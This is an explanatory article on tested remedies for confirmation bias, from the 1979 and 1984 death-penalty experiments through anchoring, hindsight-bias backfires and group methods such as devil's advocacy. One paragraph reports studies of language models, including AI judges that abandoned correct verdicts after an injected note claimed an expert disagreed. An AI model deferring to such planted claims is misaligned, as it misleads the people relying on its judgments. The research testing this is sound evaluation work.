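# Consider the Opposite and Other Tested Remedies for Confirmation Bias

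## Confirmation bias and the 1984 test of "consider the opposite"

Confirmation bias is the tendency to search for, interpret and weigh evidence in favour of a belief one already holds. For example, a detective who settles on a suspect early may look only for evidence against that suspect. Psychologists generally use the term for something people do without noticing, which excludes a barrister who knowingly calls only helpful witnesses. In his review of the research, Raymond Nickerson used it mainly for "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence", though he acknowledged that deliberate and unwitting selection are hard to tell apart in practice.

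Debiasing is any procedure meant to reduce a systematic error of judgment. Researchers have tried several on confirmation bias, including organised disagreement in groups and video game training. The simplest is an instruction to consider the opposite, which means asking how one would judge if the evidence, or the truth, pointed the other way. Its first major test, in 1984, dealt with two forms of the bias. In biased assimilation, people rate evidence as sounder when it agrees with their prior view. In confirmatory hypothesis testing, people who are still gathering evidence choose questions or tests that would mostly turn up support for the hypothesis they are testing.

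Experimenters often express the strength of a bias or a remedy as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### The death-penalty experiment of 1979

The best-known demonstration of biased assimilation is an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 whose answers were strong and consistent, 24 in favour and 24 against. Each student then read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One study compared states that had the death penalty with states that did not, the other compared murder rates before and after a state introduced it, and they reached opposite conclusions.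 The experimenters varied which method went with which finding, so that a preference for one method would not be mistaken for bias towards a conclusion.

The students first saw a card with only the result of a study, and rated from -8 to 8 how far it had shifted their views. Another card described the study's method and criticisms of it. The students then rated, again from -8 to 8, how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was. They wrote a short essay explaining their ratings, and rated the change in their views once more. Then they repeated these steps with the other study.

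The political scientists Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock updated the materials for a later replication, and their version shows roughly what such a study looked like. Two fictitious researchers choose ten pairs of neighbouring states with similar levels of urbanisation, and find more murders in the death-penalty state in eight of the ten pairs. Critics object that a different ten pairs might have produced the opposite result. The researchers reply with a second set, in which seven of the ten pairs show the same pattern. Readers can find plenty of reasons here to either fault the study or believe it, depending on which they want to do.

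Supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted than the anti-deterrence study. Opponents rated the anti-deterrence study 1.8 points better, but unlike supporters, they gave both studies negative marks for conduct.

Lord, Ross and Lepper also concluded that the mixed evidence had produced attitude polarization, meaning that opposed groups moved further apart after seeing the same evidence. By the end, supporters of capital punishment reported having moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. But when students had seen only the results, both groups reported moving in the same direction. The finding against deterrence lowered reported support by 0.7 points among supporters and 0.9 among opponents. The groups diverged after they read the methods and criticisms. Supporters then reported that each study, including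 the one against deterrence, had left them more in favour.

### What the replication confirmed

Guess and Coppock (2019), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people in 2014, using the same format and question wording. They again found skewed ratings.

| Average rating (-8 to 8) | Supporters, 1979 (24) | Opponents, 1979 (24) | Supporters, 2014 (50) | Opponents, 2014 (68) |
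|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well conducted: pro-deterrence study | 1.5 | -2.1 | 4.02 | -0.56 |
| Well conducted: anti-deterrence study | -1.6 | -0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |
| **Gap in favour of own side** | **3.1** | **1.8** | **3.24** | **2.81** |
| Convincing: pro-deterrence study | 1.4 | -2.1 | 4.00 | -1.54 |
| Convincing: anti-deterrence study | -1.8 | 0.1 | -0.10 | 0.68 |
| **Gap in favour of own side** | **3.2** | **2.2** | **4.10** | **2.22** |

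These gaps are substantial. Guess and Coppock report standard errors of 0.40 to 0.55, which imply standard deviations of very roughly 3 to 4.5 points in groups of this size. By that estimate, the gaps in people's ratings of how well the studies were conducted have a *d* between about 0.6 and 1.2.

The reported polarization also appeared again, and was larger than in 1979. Guess and Coppock nevertheless deny that either experiment shows polarization, partly because of how it was measured. Lord, Ross and Lepper asked students how much they thought their views had changed instead of recording those views before and after. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured the change directly has found polarization. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a study of quarrels over violent video games, reviews the same line of research and notes that measured attitudes moved, if anything, slightly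 closer together.

Guess and Coppock put more weight on a gap in the design. Every student in 1979 read one study on each side, so there was no comparison group to show how the evidence affected opinions. In their own larger experiment, they randomly assigned nearly 700 people to read two reports, which were both for deterrence, both against it, one of each, or neutral. Among people whose initial attitudes were in the most extreme quarters of the sample, each report against deterrence lowered belief in it by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for earlier answers. Among everyone else the drop was about 0.24. Among conservatives, the group most in favour of the death penalty, each such report lowered belief in deterrence by half a point.

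Some of the other estimates were too small to distinguish from zero, and support for capital punishment moved less than belief in deterrence did. This is reasonable, since a person can favour the penalty because they think offenders deserve it and care little whether it deters. Guess and Coppock found no group in this experiment that reliably moved against the evidence. Across their three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, they note one apparent backlash, among people who thought gun control unimportant, and it disappeared once they corrected for the number of comparisons.

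People can therefore rate a study poorly and still learn from it. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) imagines a progressive listening to her uncle's case for a border wall at a family dinner. Afterwards she likes him much less but is slightly more willing to spend money on border security. Coppock thinks writers on attitude change often confuse the two reactions and say that people "reject" evidence when they only dislike it. He estimates that an op-ed or a summary of a scientific finding usually moves people on both sides of an issue by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

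Polarization is in doubt, so a procedure meant to prevent it may address something that seldom happens. Skewed ratings of evidence are well established, which makes them a better target for a remedy. They matter most where the rating is itself the decision, as when a referee judges a paper or an investigator decides which witness to trust. But someone with good grounds for a belief has some reason to doubt a study that contradicts it, just as a chemist would doubt a thermometer that showed water boiling at 60 degrees. Equal ratings for both studies are therefore a sign that the studies' conclusions no longer influence the ratings, but the ratings could still be wrong.

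### The two experiments of 1984

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, traced several errors of social judgment to one cause, people's failure to consider possibilities at odds with their current beliefs. They credited Francis Bacon with noticing this failure first. If this explanation is right, anything that gets people to consider such possibilities should reduce the bias. They tested this in two experiments with 150 participants in all, one on biased assimilation and the other on confirmatory hypothesis testing. Both experiments compared prompting people to consider the opposite with simply asking them to be fair.

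The experiment on biased assimilation repeated the 1979 death-penalty procedure with new instructions. The psychologist Tom Stafford quotes both sets of instructions in *How to overcome bias* (2017). One group was told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror with a duty to weigh everything impartially. The other group was told nothing about fairness, only to ask themselves at each step "whether you would have made the same high or low evaluations" if exactly the same study had come out "on the other side of the issue".

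A supporter of the death penalty who is about to praise a study for its careful choice of states must first imagine that the same states had shown more murders where the penalty was in force. If the choice of states now looks suspicious, the supporter was praising the result, not the method. The instruction gives readers a way to check their judgment before they rate a study, without telling them what rating to give.

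According to Stafford, participants who were asked to be unbiased showed the same bias as the students in the 1979 study, with supporters taking the evidence to favour the death penalty and opponents taking it to favour abolition. Participants who considered the opposite did not rate the study that supported their view above the one that challenged it. Their views also did not become more extreme, although this result is less impressive after Guess and Coppock's work than it must have seemed in 1984.

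To study confirmatory hypothesis testing, Lord and colleagues used an interview task from the psychologists Mark Snyder and William Swann. Snyder and Swann had asked people to find out whether a stranger had a certain personality by choosing interview questions from a list. People checking for an extrovert tended to choose questions like what the stranger would do to liven up a dull party, while people checking for an introvert asked what the stranger disliked about noisy parties. Almost anyone can answer either question, and almost any answer makes the speaker sound like the type the interviewer had in mind, so the interviewer learns very little even though the answers seem to confirm the hypothesis.

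Here too, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the request to be fair did. The agreement between the experiments is useful because the tasks were so different. The death-penalty readers held strong political convictions and were judging evidence already in front of them, while the interviewers had no obvious stake in the hypothesis they were given about a stranger and were deciding what evidence to collect.

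One weakness of the interview task is that its list was full of loaded questions, so participants would look biased almost whatever they chose. When later experimenters offered more neutral questions, such as whether the person shies away from social interactions, participants mostly chose the ones that would distinguish introverts from extroverts, and leaned only slightly towards the trait they were checking for. Asking about the trait one expects to find is also not always a mistake. Someone who suspects that a hidden number is 3 learns as much from "Is it odd?" as from "Is it even?". The interview experiment therefore shows that the strategy can undo a bias that the materials encouraged, but it is weaker evidence about interviewers who write their own questions.

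Lord and colleagues also prompted participants to consider the opposite without any instruction, by changing the materials so that the contrary possibility stood out. This too corrected the bias more than asking participants to be fair.

### Compliance, motive and method

When an experiment tells people how to think, participants may guess what result the experimenter wants and supply it, so measured bias falls even though their judgment hasn't changed. The comparison with the "be unbiased" instruction is valuable mainly because it helps test this possibility. Lord and colleagues call that instruction the "more demand-laden" of the two, meaning that it signals the desired answer more strongly, because it tells people outright that the experimenter wants fair ratings. If participants were simply trying to please the experimenter, those told to be unbiased should have improved more than those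 told to consider the opposite, but they improved less.

That rules out the simplest kind of compliance, but participants may still have complied in a subtler way. Most people who are told to "be unbiased" probably believe they already are, so they can obey without changing anything. The consider-the-opposite instruction names a specific act, which for the death-penalty readers was close to what the experimenters measured. A participant who asks herself whether she would have given the same mark if the result had been reversed can easily guess that the marks should match, and make them match.

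The same worry has come up in more recent work with police cases. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* instructed some participants to look for evidence that would falsify a scenario, then measured what kinds of investigative steps they proposed. They might only have been repeating the instruction. The investigators answer that participants also proposed more of a kind of step that their own instructions had not mentioned. In the 1984 paper, participants in the version that used materials had no instruction to repeat, so their improvement is harder to attribute to obedience, though sufficiently pointed materials can also give a hint.

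Stafford also draws a conclusion about why people are biased. According to the motivational account, people believe what they want to believe, and the cure is to make them want the truth. The cognitive account is that they already want the truth but lack a method for finding it, because they fail to imagine how things might be otherwise. Since the appeal to fairness failed and considering the opposite worked, Stafford sides with the cognitive account, at least for the kind of reasoning the experiment tested, and calls the finding good news for our faith in human nature.

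The evidence is stronger on which instruction reduces bias than on whether motivation causes it. A sentence asking people to be fair is a weak way to change what they want. Someone with a strong wish to keep believing in deterrence could read it, agree with it, and go on as before, so its failure is weak evidence about how much that wish contributed to the bias. The success of "consider the opposite" is just as ambiguous. A reader may examine a study that contradicts her view closely and accept one that supports it too easily because she wants her view to be true, and a rule that makes her examine both closely will reduce the bias whatever caused it. The safer conclusion is that for these participants the wish to be fair, or at least an appeal to it, was not enough, and the procedure supplied something it lacked. Later researchers have offered more specific explanations of what the procedure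 supplies.

The small samples also call for some caution. If 150 people were divided between two experiments with at least two conditions each, the groups averaged fewer than forty, and each group in the death-penalty experiment was split again into supporters and opponents. Two groups of about 38 give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if its *d* is around 0.65 or more. The request to be fair may therefore have had a small benefit that went undetected, and considering the opposite may have left some bias behind. Stafford writes that participants who considered the opposite "completely overcame" biased assimilation. Lord and colleagues claim only a "greater corrective effect" in their abstract, and samples of this size can't support a stronger claim.

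The 1984 comparison also seems never to have been directly replicated, as Guess and Coppock did with the 1979 experiment. Its support comes largely from experiments that test similar instructions against other errors. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review, describes the laboratory evidence as abundant and lists successes against overconfidence and hindsight bias as well as confirmation bias. It also notes that the laboratory samples were students, although a few studies of managers and police officers have had good results. None of these studies repeats the 1984 comparison between teaching people a method and asking them to be fair, and the argument that the result reflects more than compliance depends on that comparison.

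## Why naming reasons against a belief helps, and when it backfires

Psychologists often explain the effect of considering the opposite through memory. People who ask themselves whether something is true tend to begin by recalling facts that fit it, which makes those facts easier to recall again. They then judge by what comes to mind most easily instead of searching through everything they know, so their judgment leans towards the idea they started with. Deliberately searching for contrary reasons makes other facts easy to recall too, so the judgment rests on a more balanced sample of what they know.

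*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) gives the example of someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. To test whether 40,000 could be right, the person thinks of Mercedes and BMW. Expensive cars are then easiest to remember, so the person's own estimate is high. Thinking of reasons why 40,000 might be wrong would also bring cheaper cars to mind.

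This account would explain why asking people to be fair did so little in 1984. A fair-minded person can still judge from a one-sided sample without noticing what is missing. If the account is right, writing down reasons against a belief should change a judgment, while writing down reasons for it should change little, because people already have those in mind. Strong contrary reasons should also have more effect than weak ones. Most of the experiments that test these predictions study related biases, such as overconfidence and hindsight bias, rather than confirmation bias itself. The same one-sided recall may cause all of them, but a remedy that works on one will not necessarily work on the others.

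### Reasons for and reasons against

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) studied overconfidence, which means being surer of one's answers than their accuracy justifies. Participants answered ten general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For each question, they chose an answer and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was correct. They then did the same for ten more questions, but first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer.

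On the ordinary questions, the 68 participants with usable data were 72.0% confident on average and got 62.9% right. When they listed reasons, their confidence fell to 69.7% and their accuracy rose to 66.9%, although the rise in accuracy could have been due to chance. Their overconfidence shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8.

Either effort or practice might have produced the improvement, since listing reasons takes effort and everyone had already practised on the ordinary questions. A second experiment, with 200 people, helped to separate these explanations. Participants chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. The table shows their overconfidence and their calibration error, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. If the calibration error were zero, people would be right on, for example, exactly 80% of the answers they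 were 80% confident in.

| What participants wrote | Overconfidence, without → with reasons (points) | Calibration error, without → with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Every reason for and against both answers | 9.1 → 2.8 | .022 → .005 |
| One reason supporting their answer | 9.8 → 9.4 | .020 → .018 |
| One reason against their answer | 7.4 → 5.2 | .015 → .009 |
| One reason of each kind | 6.7 → 5.7 | .012 → .006 |

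Writing one contrary reason improved calibration, but the fall in overconfidence was too small to distinguish from chance. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, as the memory account predicts. Both tasks took about the same effort and followed the same amount of practice, so neither effort nor practice explains the results well.

People who wrote one supporting and one contrary reason did not improve reliably. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the contrary reasons often merely qualified the supporting ones, and suggested that naming even one supporting reason might be enough to trigger the bias. The table only weakly supports this, since calibration error fell by .006 both in this group and in the group that wrote only contrary reasons.

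People also found it hard to produce contrary reasons. Of the 66 people told to write one for each answer, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. Telling people to consider the opposite may therefore fail because they do not do it, and asking them to write their reasons down at least shows when this happens.

One result from the first experiment fits the memory account poorly. Participants rated the strength of every reason they listed. The stronger their first reason for the chosen answer, the more confident they were, with a correlation of .66, but the strength of the contrary reasons was unrelated to confidence. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write contrary reasons lowers people's confidence in general, but that people still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surer of. If so, the exercise made participants more cautious without making them weigh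 the objections they had written.

### Arguments add a push of their own

The car experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues tested the remedy on experts who had good information in front of them. The bias was anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number the person has just considered. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 mechanics and dealers and told each that he thought it should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. He told half of them that a friend thought his price was too high (or too low), and asked them for reasons against the price. He then asked all 60 what they thought the car was worth.

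Experts who gave no arguments valued the car at 3,563 marks on average after hearing the high price and 2,520 after the low one, a gap of 1,043 marks. Arguing against the suggested price cut the gap by about two-thirds, to 347 marks, with averages of 3,130 and 2,783.

The friend's disagreement may explain some of this effect. Only the experts who gave arguments heard about it, and it was itself a second opinion. Mussweiler and colleagues consider a similar objection, that mechanics hesitate to contradict a customer's price until the customer invites criticism of it. They reply that experts who thought of more arguments against the high price gave lower estimates. But this correlation fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and there was no reliable correlation for the low price.

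Their second experiment reduced the problem by using numbers that participants believed were random. They asked 31 students to estimate the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated to stand. Before each estimate, the students considered whether the chance was above or below one of these numbers, either 20% or 80%. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and others listed none.

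Estimates moved about half a standard deviation in the direction of the arguments, whichever number the students had seen. The difference between estimates made after seeing 80% and after seeing 20% did not reliably shrink. The arguments seem to have had a separate effect, which offset the anchor's effect when the two pointed in opposite directions and added to it when they pointed in the same direction.

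Considering the opposite can also overcorrect an estimate. Students who saw an anchor of 80% and argued against the event gave lower estimates than students who saw an anchor of 20% and argued for it, which reversed the usual effect of the anchor. With only about ten students in each group, this could be due to chance. But Mussweiler and colleagues accept the general point that considering the opposite can distort an initially accurate judgment.

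### Any plausible alternative

Many beliefs have no single opposite. A manager who expects sales to rise could be wrong because they fall or stay the same. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether considering any plausible alternative would reduce bias. They used a bias that is easy to create in a laboratory, in which people who explain why something might be true come to think it more likely, even when they know the explanation was only an exercise.

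In their first experiment, students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. The evidence favoured no particular link between taking risks and doing the job well. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why risk-taking might not matter. The students then rated the link from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive).

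Students who explained nothing gave an average rating of 8.2, compared with 10.1 for those who explained a positive link and 5.9 for those who explained a negative one. Explaining a second possibility removed the bias whichever pair students explained, with averages between 8.2 and 8.9. If students had just averaged the effects of their two explanations, those who explained both a negative link and the absence of a link would have given an average rating of about 7. They averaged 8.2 or 8.5, depending on the order of the explanations.

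In the second experiment, students predicted the result of a football match between two invented school teams, Norwood and Medway. Some explained both a narrow win and a convincing win for the same team, so they had considered two outcomes but never a win for the other team. Their recall was still slanted. Of the one-sided facts they remembered, 69% favoured Medway if they had explained two Medway wins, compared with 56% if they had explained two Norwood wins. Yet their predictions did not differ reliably from those of students who had explained nothing.

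Slanted memories did not produce slanted predictions here, so the remedy cannot work only by balancing what people remember. Hirt and Markman propose that explaining a second outcome makes people realise that the event is less predictable than they thought, and that they then imagine further possibilities on their own. In the firefighter experiment, students who gave two explanations mentioned other possibilities about as often as the ones they had been asked to explain. In a third experiment, the remedy's effect depended on how plausible the alternative seemed, so a far-fetched one may do little good.

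The experimenters had created these biases only minutes earlier, and the teams and firefighters involved meant nothing to the students. A belief that someone has defended for years may be much harder to weaken with one alternative explanation.

### When the search is too hard

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that listing ten contrary reasons reduced hindsight bias less than listing two, which suggests that such reasons don't work only by their content. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows how it turned out. The researchers gave 79 students an account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most learned who had won, and estimated how likely they would have thought that result if they had not known it. Some first listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

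Students who did not know the result gave either side a 48% chance on average. Those who knew it and listed no thoughts gave the winner a 58% chance, which is ordinary hindsight bias. Students who had to list two thoughts put the chance at 54%, and those who had to list ten put it at 68%. In an earlier experiment with 56 students, listing ten thoughts also made the alternative result seem less likely than listing two did.

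Sanna and colleagues attribute the backfire to the difficulty of the task. Students with a target of ten averaged fewer than nine and found the task much harder than those with a target of two. They may have concluded from this difficulty that there were not many ways for other outcomes to happen. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Schwarz and others, people who had to recall twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six.

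Long lists may also backfire because the later reasons are poor, which makes the alternative look weak. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2003) provides some evidence against this explanation. Sanna and Schwarz asked participants for four or twelve thoughts about how a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have gone differently. Listing twelve thoughts increased hindsight bias, except when participants attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. Poor reasons alone would not explain that exception.

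This evidence needs more caution than the rest because Lawrence Sanna was an author of both backfire papers. *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (Retraction Watch, 2013) reports that he resigned from the University of Michigan after questions about his work. The eighth retracted article was a different paper, but it also dealt with feelings of ease in judgments of the past, and its retraction notice called the data invalid. The assertiveness experiment gives the general idea some support independent of Sanna's work. The backfire effect would be more convincing if an independent laboratory had reproduced it.

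For now, it is sensible to ask people for a few contrary reasons, without setting a target they will struggle to reach. In the experiments by Koriat and colleagues, one reason was enough to improve calibration. The improvement was larger when people wrote down every reason they could find, but they could stop when they ran out. They averaged only about three reasons per question, counting those for and against both answers. Asking for a small number does not guarantee a benefit, however. In the Gurkha experiment, listing two thoughts did not reliably reduce hindsight bias compared with listing none.

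How people interpret the difficulty of finding objections also matters. An expert who searches hard and finds none has some reason to feel more confident, whereas a beginner may find none because they don't know enough. Another way around the problem is to have someone else supply the counter-arguments.

### Tables, number rules and language models

The analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts, uses a table to make them look for contrary evidence. Analysts write rival explanations across the top and evidence down the side, then mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour. Controlled tests have given the method limited support. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Paul Lehner and colleagues, 2008)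 found that it reduced the bias only among people who had not worked in intelligence analysis. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. They found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, and signs that it could make judgments less consistent and less accurate. The analysts trained in the method also skipped some of its steps.

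Contrary possibilities also matter when people gather evidence. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a hidden rule, and let them propose other triples to discover it. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so only a triple that broke the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 3, could show that the guess was too narrow. The six people whose first announced rule was correct had proposed an average of 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 among those whose first announcement was wrong. Triples that fit a guess can also be useful, because they can show that the guess is broader than the true rule.

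Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models from 2025 or earlier a version of this game, with two prompts based on remedies for people. One told the model to propose a triple opposite to its last in some respect, and the other told it to find two rules, one for triples that fit and one for those that do not. Averaged over both prompts, the success rate of six models that reason at length before answering rose from 42% of games to 56%. For five models that answer directly, it rose from 19% to 25% with the "opposites" prompt but fell to 13% with the two-rule prompt. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied AI judges that check other AI systems' work, and added a note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. A one-line warning to the judge Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut the share of correct verdicts that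 the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but in people that bias favours a belief they already hold, whereas these judges deferred to someone else's. In about two-thirds of its harmful reversals, Sonnet had reached the right conclusion before abandoning it, so a lack of contrary evidence was not usually the problem.

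## Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in groups

People who struggle to find objections to their own ideas can get them from someone else. Like-minded groups also tend to look for evidence that supports the option they already prefer, even though their members know different things and should be good at raising objections. Management researchers have tested two procedures that build disagreement into a meeting. In devil's advocacy, a person or subgroup has the job of attacking a proposal but doesn't have to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, a second team draws up a rival plan based on opposing assumptions, and the group debates the two plans before deciding.

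### How the two procedures work

Suppose the managers of a bakery chain want to sell frozen bread through supermarkets. They assume that supermarket shoppers will pay extra for the brand, and that people who buy the frozen bread will keep coming to the bakeries.

In devil's advocacy, the managers write down the plan and its assumptions and give them to a critic. The critic argues that regular customers may buy the frozen loaf instead of visiting the shops, so the chain would lose its most profitable sales. She doesn't have to say what the chain should do instead. The managers revise the plan, perhaps by supplying supermarkets only in towns where they have no shop, and she criticizes the new version. They repeat this until the group is willing to accept the plan.

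In dialectical inquiry, a second team takes the same sales figures and reverses the assumptions. It supposes that customers come for bread fresh from the oven and that supermarket sales would replace shop sales, so it proposes opening more shops. The two teams present their plans and argue about the assumptions. The group then decides which assumptions it believes and uses them to build a plan that may differ from both originals.

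Richard Mason introduced dialectical inquiry in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969). He thought a good planning method should expose the assumptions behind a plan and suggest better ones, which existing methods often failed to do. He tried his own method at RMK Abrasives. *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992), a dissertation that reviews this research, describes how the company's top executives had split into two camps with almost opposite views of how to run it. Mason presented both sides himself, taking ordinary figures, such as profit and return on investment, and showing that each could support either plan. At a bakery chain, for example, a rise in shop sales could mean that the brand is strong enough for supermarkets, or that the chain should invest in its shops. After watching the debate, the executives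 wrote a new plan.

Mason's use of the figures resembles the "consider the opposite" instruction of 1984, because both make people look at the same evidence from the other side. His field study suggests that the method can expose hidden assumptions. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the executives reached a better plan than they would have through ordinary discussion.

### Does a rival plan add anything to a critique?

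Preparing a rival plan takes much more work than writing a critique. It may also lead a group to choose between two flawed plans instead of examining the assumptions of either. Richard Cosier, a management researcher, therefore questioned whether dialectical inquiry had any advantage over devil's advocacy.

In 1978 Cosier and two colleagues had 108 business students manage a simulated shop that sold two products. Over eight rounds, the students set prices, advertising, promotions and the mix of products. After the second round, each student received an expert's plan alone, the plan with a critique, the plan with a counterplan, or no advice. According to Simko, students who read the critique made more profit in all three simulated markets than those who read the counterplan or the expert's plan alone. They also made more profit than the students without advice in two of the markets.

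Charles Schwenk tested the question more directly in 1982 by giving some students a critique, some a counterplan, and some both. Students who received the critique, with or without the counterplan, did better than those who received only the counterplan. The critique seems to have accounted for most of the improvement.

Supporters of dialectical inquiry replied that these experiments, in which students read a counterplan alone, had left out the debate. Ian Mitroff, who developed the method with Mason, described it as a way for people with a stake in a decision to learn from heated argument and invent new options, rather than pick the best one from a fixed list. Cosier's and Schwenk's results are therefore better evidence about written advice than about meetings.

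### Comparisons with consensus

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) tested both methods in groups that argued. Teams of MBA students analysed a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus, in which members talk until they find a plan they can all accept. Judges who taught and researched management rated each team's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Simko reports that both conflict methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and that dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

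Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with middle managers who worked on strategic planning, and had each group use its method more than once. Both conflict methods again led to better decisions than consensus, but to lower acceptance of them. This time the two conflict methods did not differ. With experience, groups made better decisions in less time, and members reacted more favourably. The extra friction may therefore come partly from learning an unfamiliar procedure, although experience helped the consensus groups too.

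One explanation for the better decisions is that conflict makes fuller use of each member's abilities. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups using either conflict method did significantly better than that average, but consensus groups did not.

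A business case has no correct answer, so these results depend on judges' opinions of written plans. Simko instead used a computerised business game, in which teams of undergraduates, MBA students or managers ran competing firms. Groups using dialectical inquiry again outperformed consensus groups. So did groups using a variation that Simko designed, and their members perceived significantly less conflict than those using the standard method. If that result holds up, groups may be able to benefit from structured disagreement with less ill feeling.

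### Which method is better?

Schwenk (1989) tried to settle the dispute by combining the results of earlier studies in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*. According to Simko, he concluded that neither method was better than the other at introducing conflict into strategic decisions. This counts against strong claims for either method, but an average across studies can hide differences between tasks.

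Later experiments tended to favor devil's advocacy. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups using devil's advocacy considered more solutions to a case problem and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry or an expert's plan. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Those using devil's advocacy took longer but produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result.

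Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) reviewed 52 studies published since Mason's. The case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favoured devil's advocacy, perhaps because executives with real differences get more out of a full debate than students do. But Simko notes that the field studies did not compare dialectical inquiry with other methods, so they can't show that devil's advocacy would have worked less well in the same companies. Devil's advocacy also takes less work, so it is the more sensible default unless a group needs a second plan anyway.

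### Better decisions and less bias

A method can improve a group's decisions without reducing confirmation bias. The critic at the bakery might point out that the managers forgot the cost of freezer lorries. Including that cost would improve the plan, even if the managers kept reading every sales report as support for it. A group could also gather evidence for and against a plan evenly and still choose badly.

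The experiments with business cases mostly measured the quality of plans. Schweiger and colleagues came closer to measuring bias when they asked managers how much they had re-evaluated their own assumptions. Managers in the conflict groups reported doing this more than those in the consensus groups. But these were self-reports, as were the measures of attitude change in the 1979 death-penalty experiment.

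In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey measured how strongly groups favoured information that supported their preferred option, which is one form of confirmation bias. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had individually preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used devil's advocacy.

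Real disagreement prevented one-sided searching more effectively than devil's advocacy. Differences in the groups' confidence partly explained this result, which suggests that disagreement works partly by making people less sure they have found the answer. A group with a real dissenter also has less of a shared preference to defend. An assigned critic in a like-minded group may go back to agreeing with everyone else when the exercise ends.

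The 201 participants formed only 67 groups, or about 17 for each combination of conditions. That is enough to detect a large difference but gives only a rough estimate of how much devil's advocacy helps.

Real disagreement can also improve decisions. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 three-person groups a hiring decision with four candidates. In this hidden profile task, each member had only part of the relevant information, and the group had to combine it to identify the best candidate. Groups whose members started out preferring different candidates made better decisions than groups whose members agreed.

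### Sincere and assigned dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that playing devil's advocate is a poor substitute for sincere disagreement. Because an assigned critic may argue less well, she designed an experiment in which sincere and assigned critics made identical arguments. As she explains in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), participants discussed a compensation case with people whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low payment. In some versions, another person argued for a high payment, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

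Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of devil's advocacy with authentic dissent, the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their initial view. This is a serious objection to using the technique against confirmation bias, because people who think up a defence against every criticism may end up with a more one-sided set of reasons than they started with.

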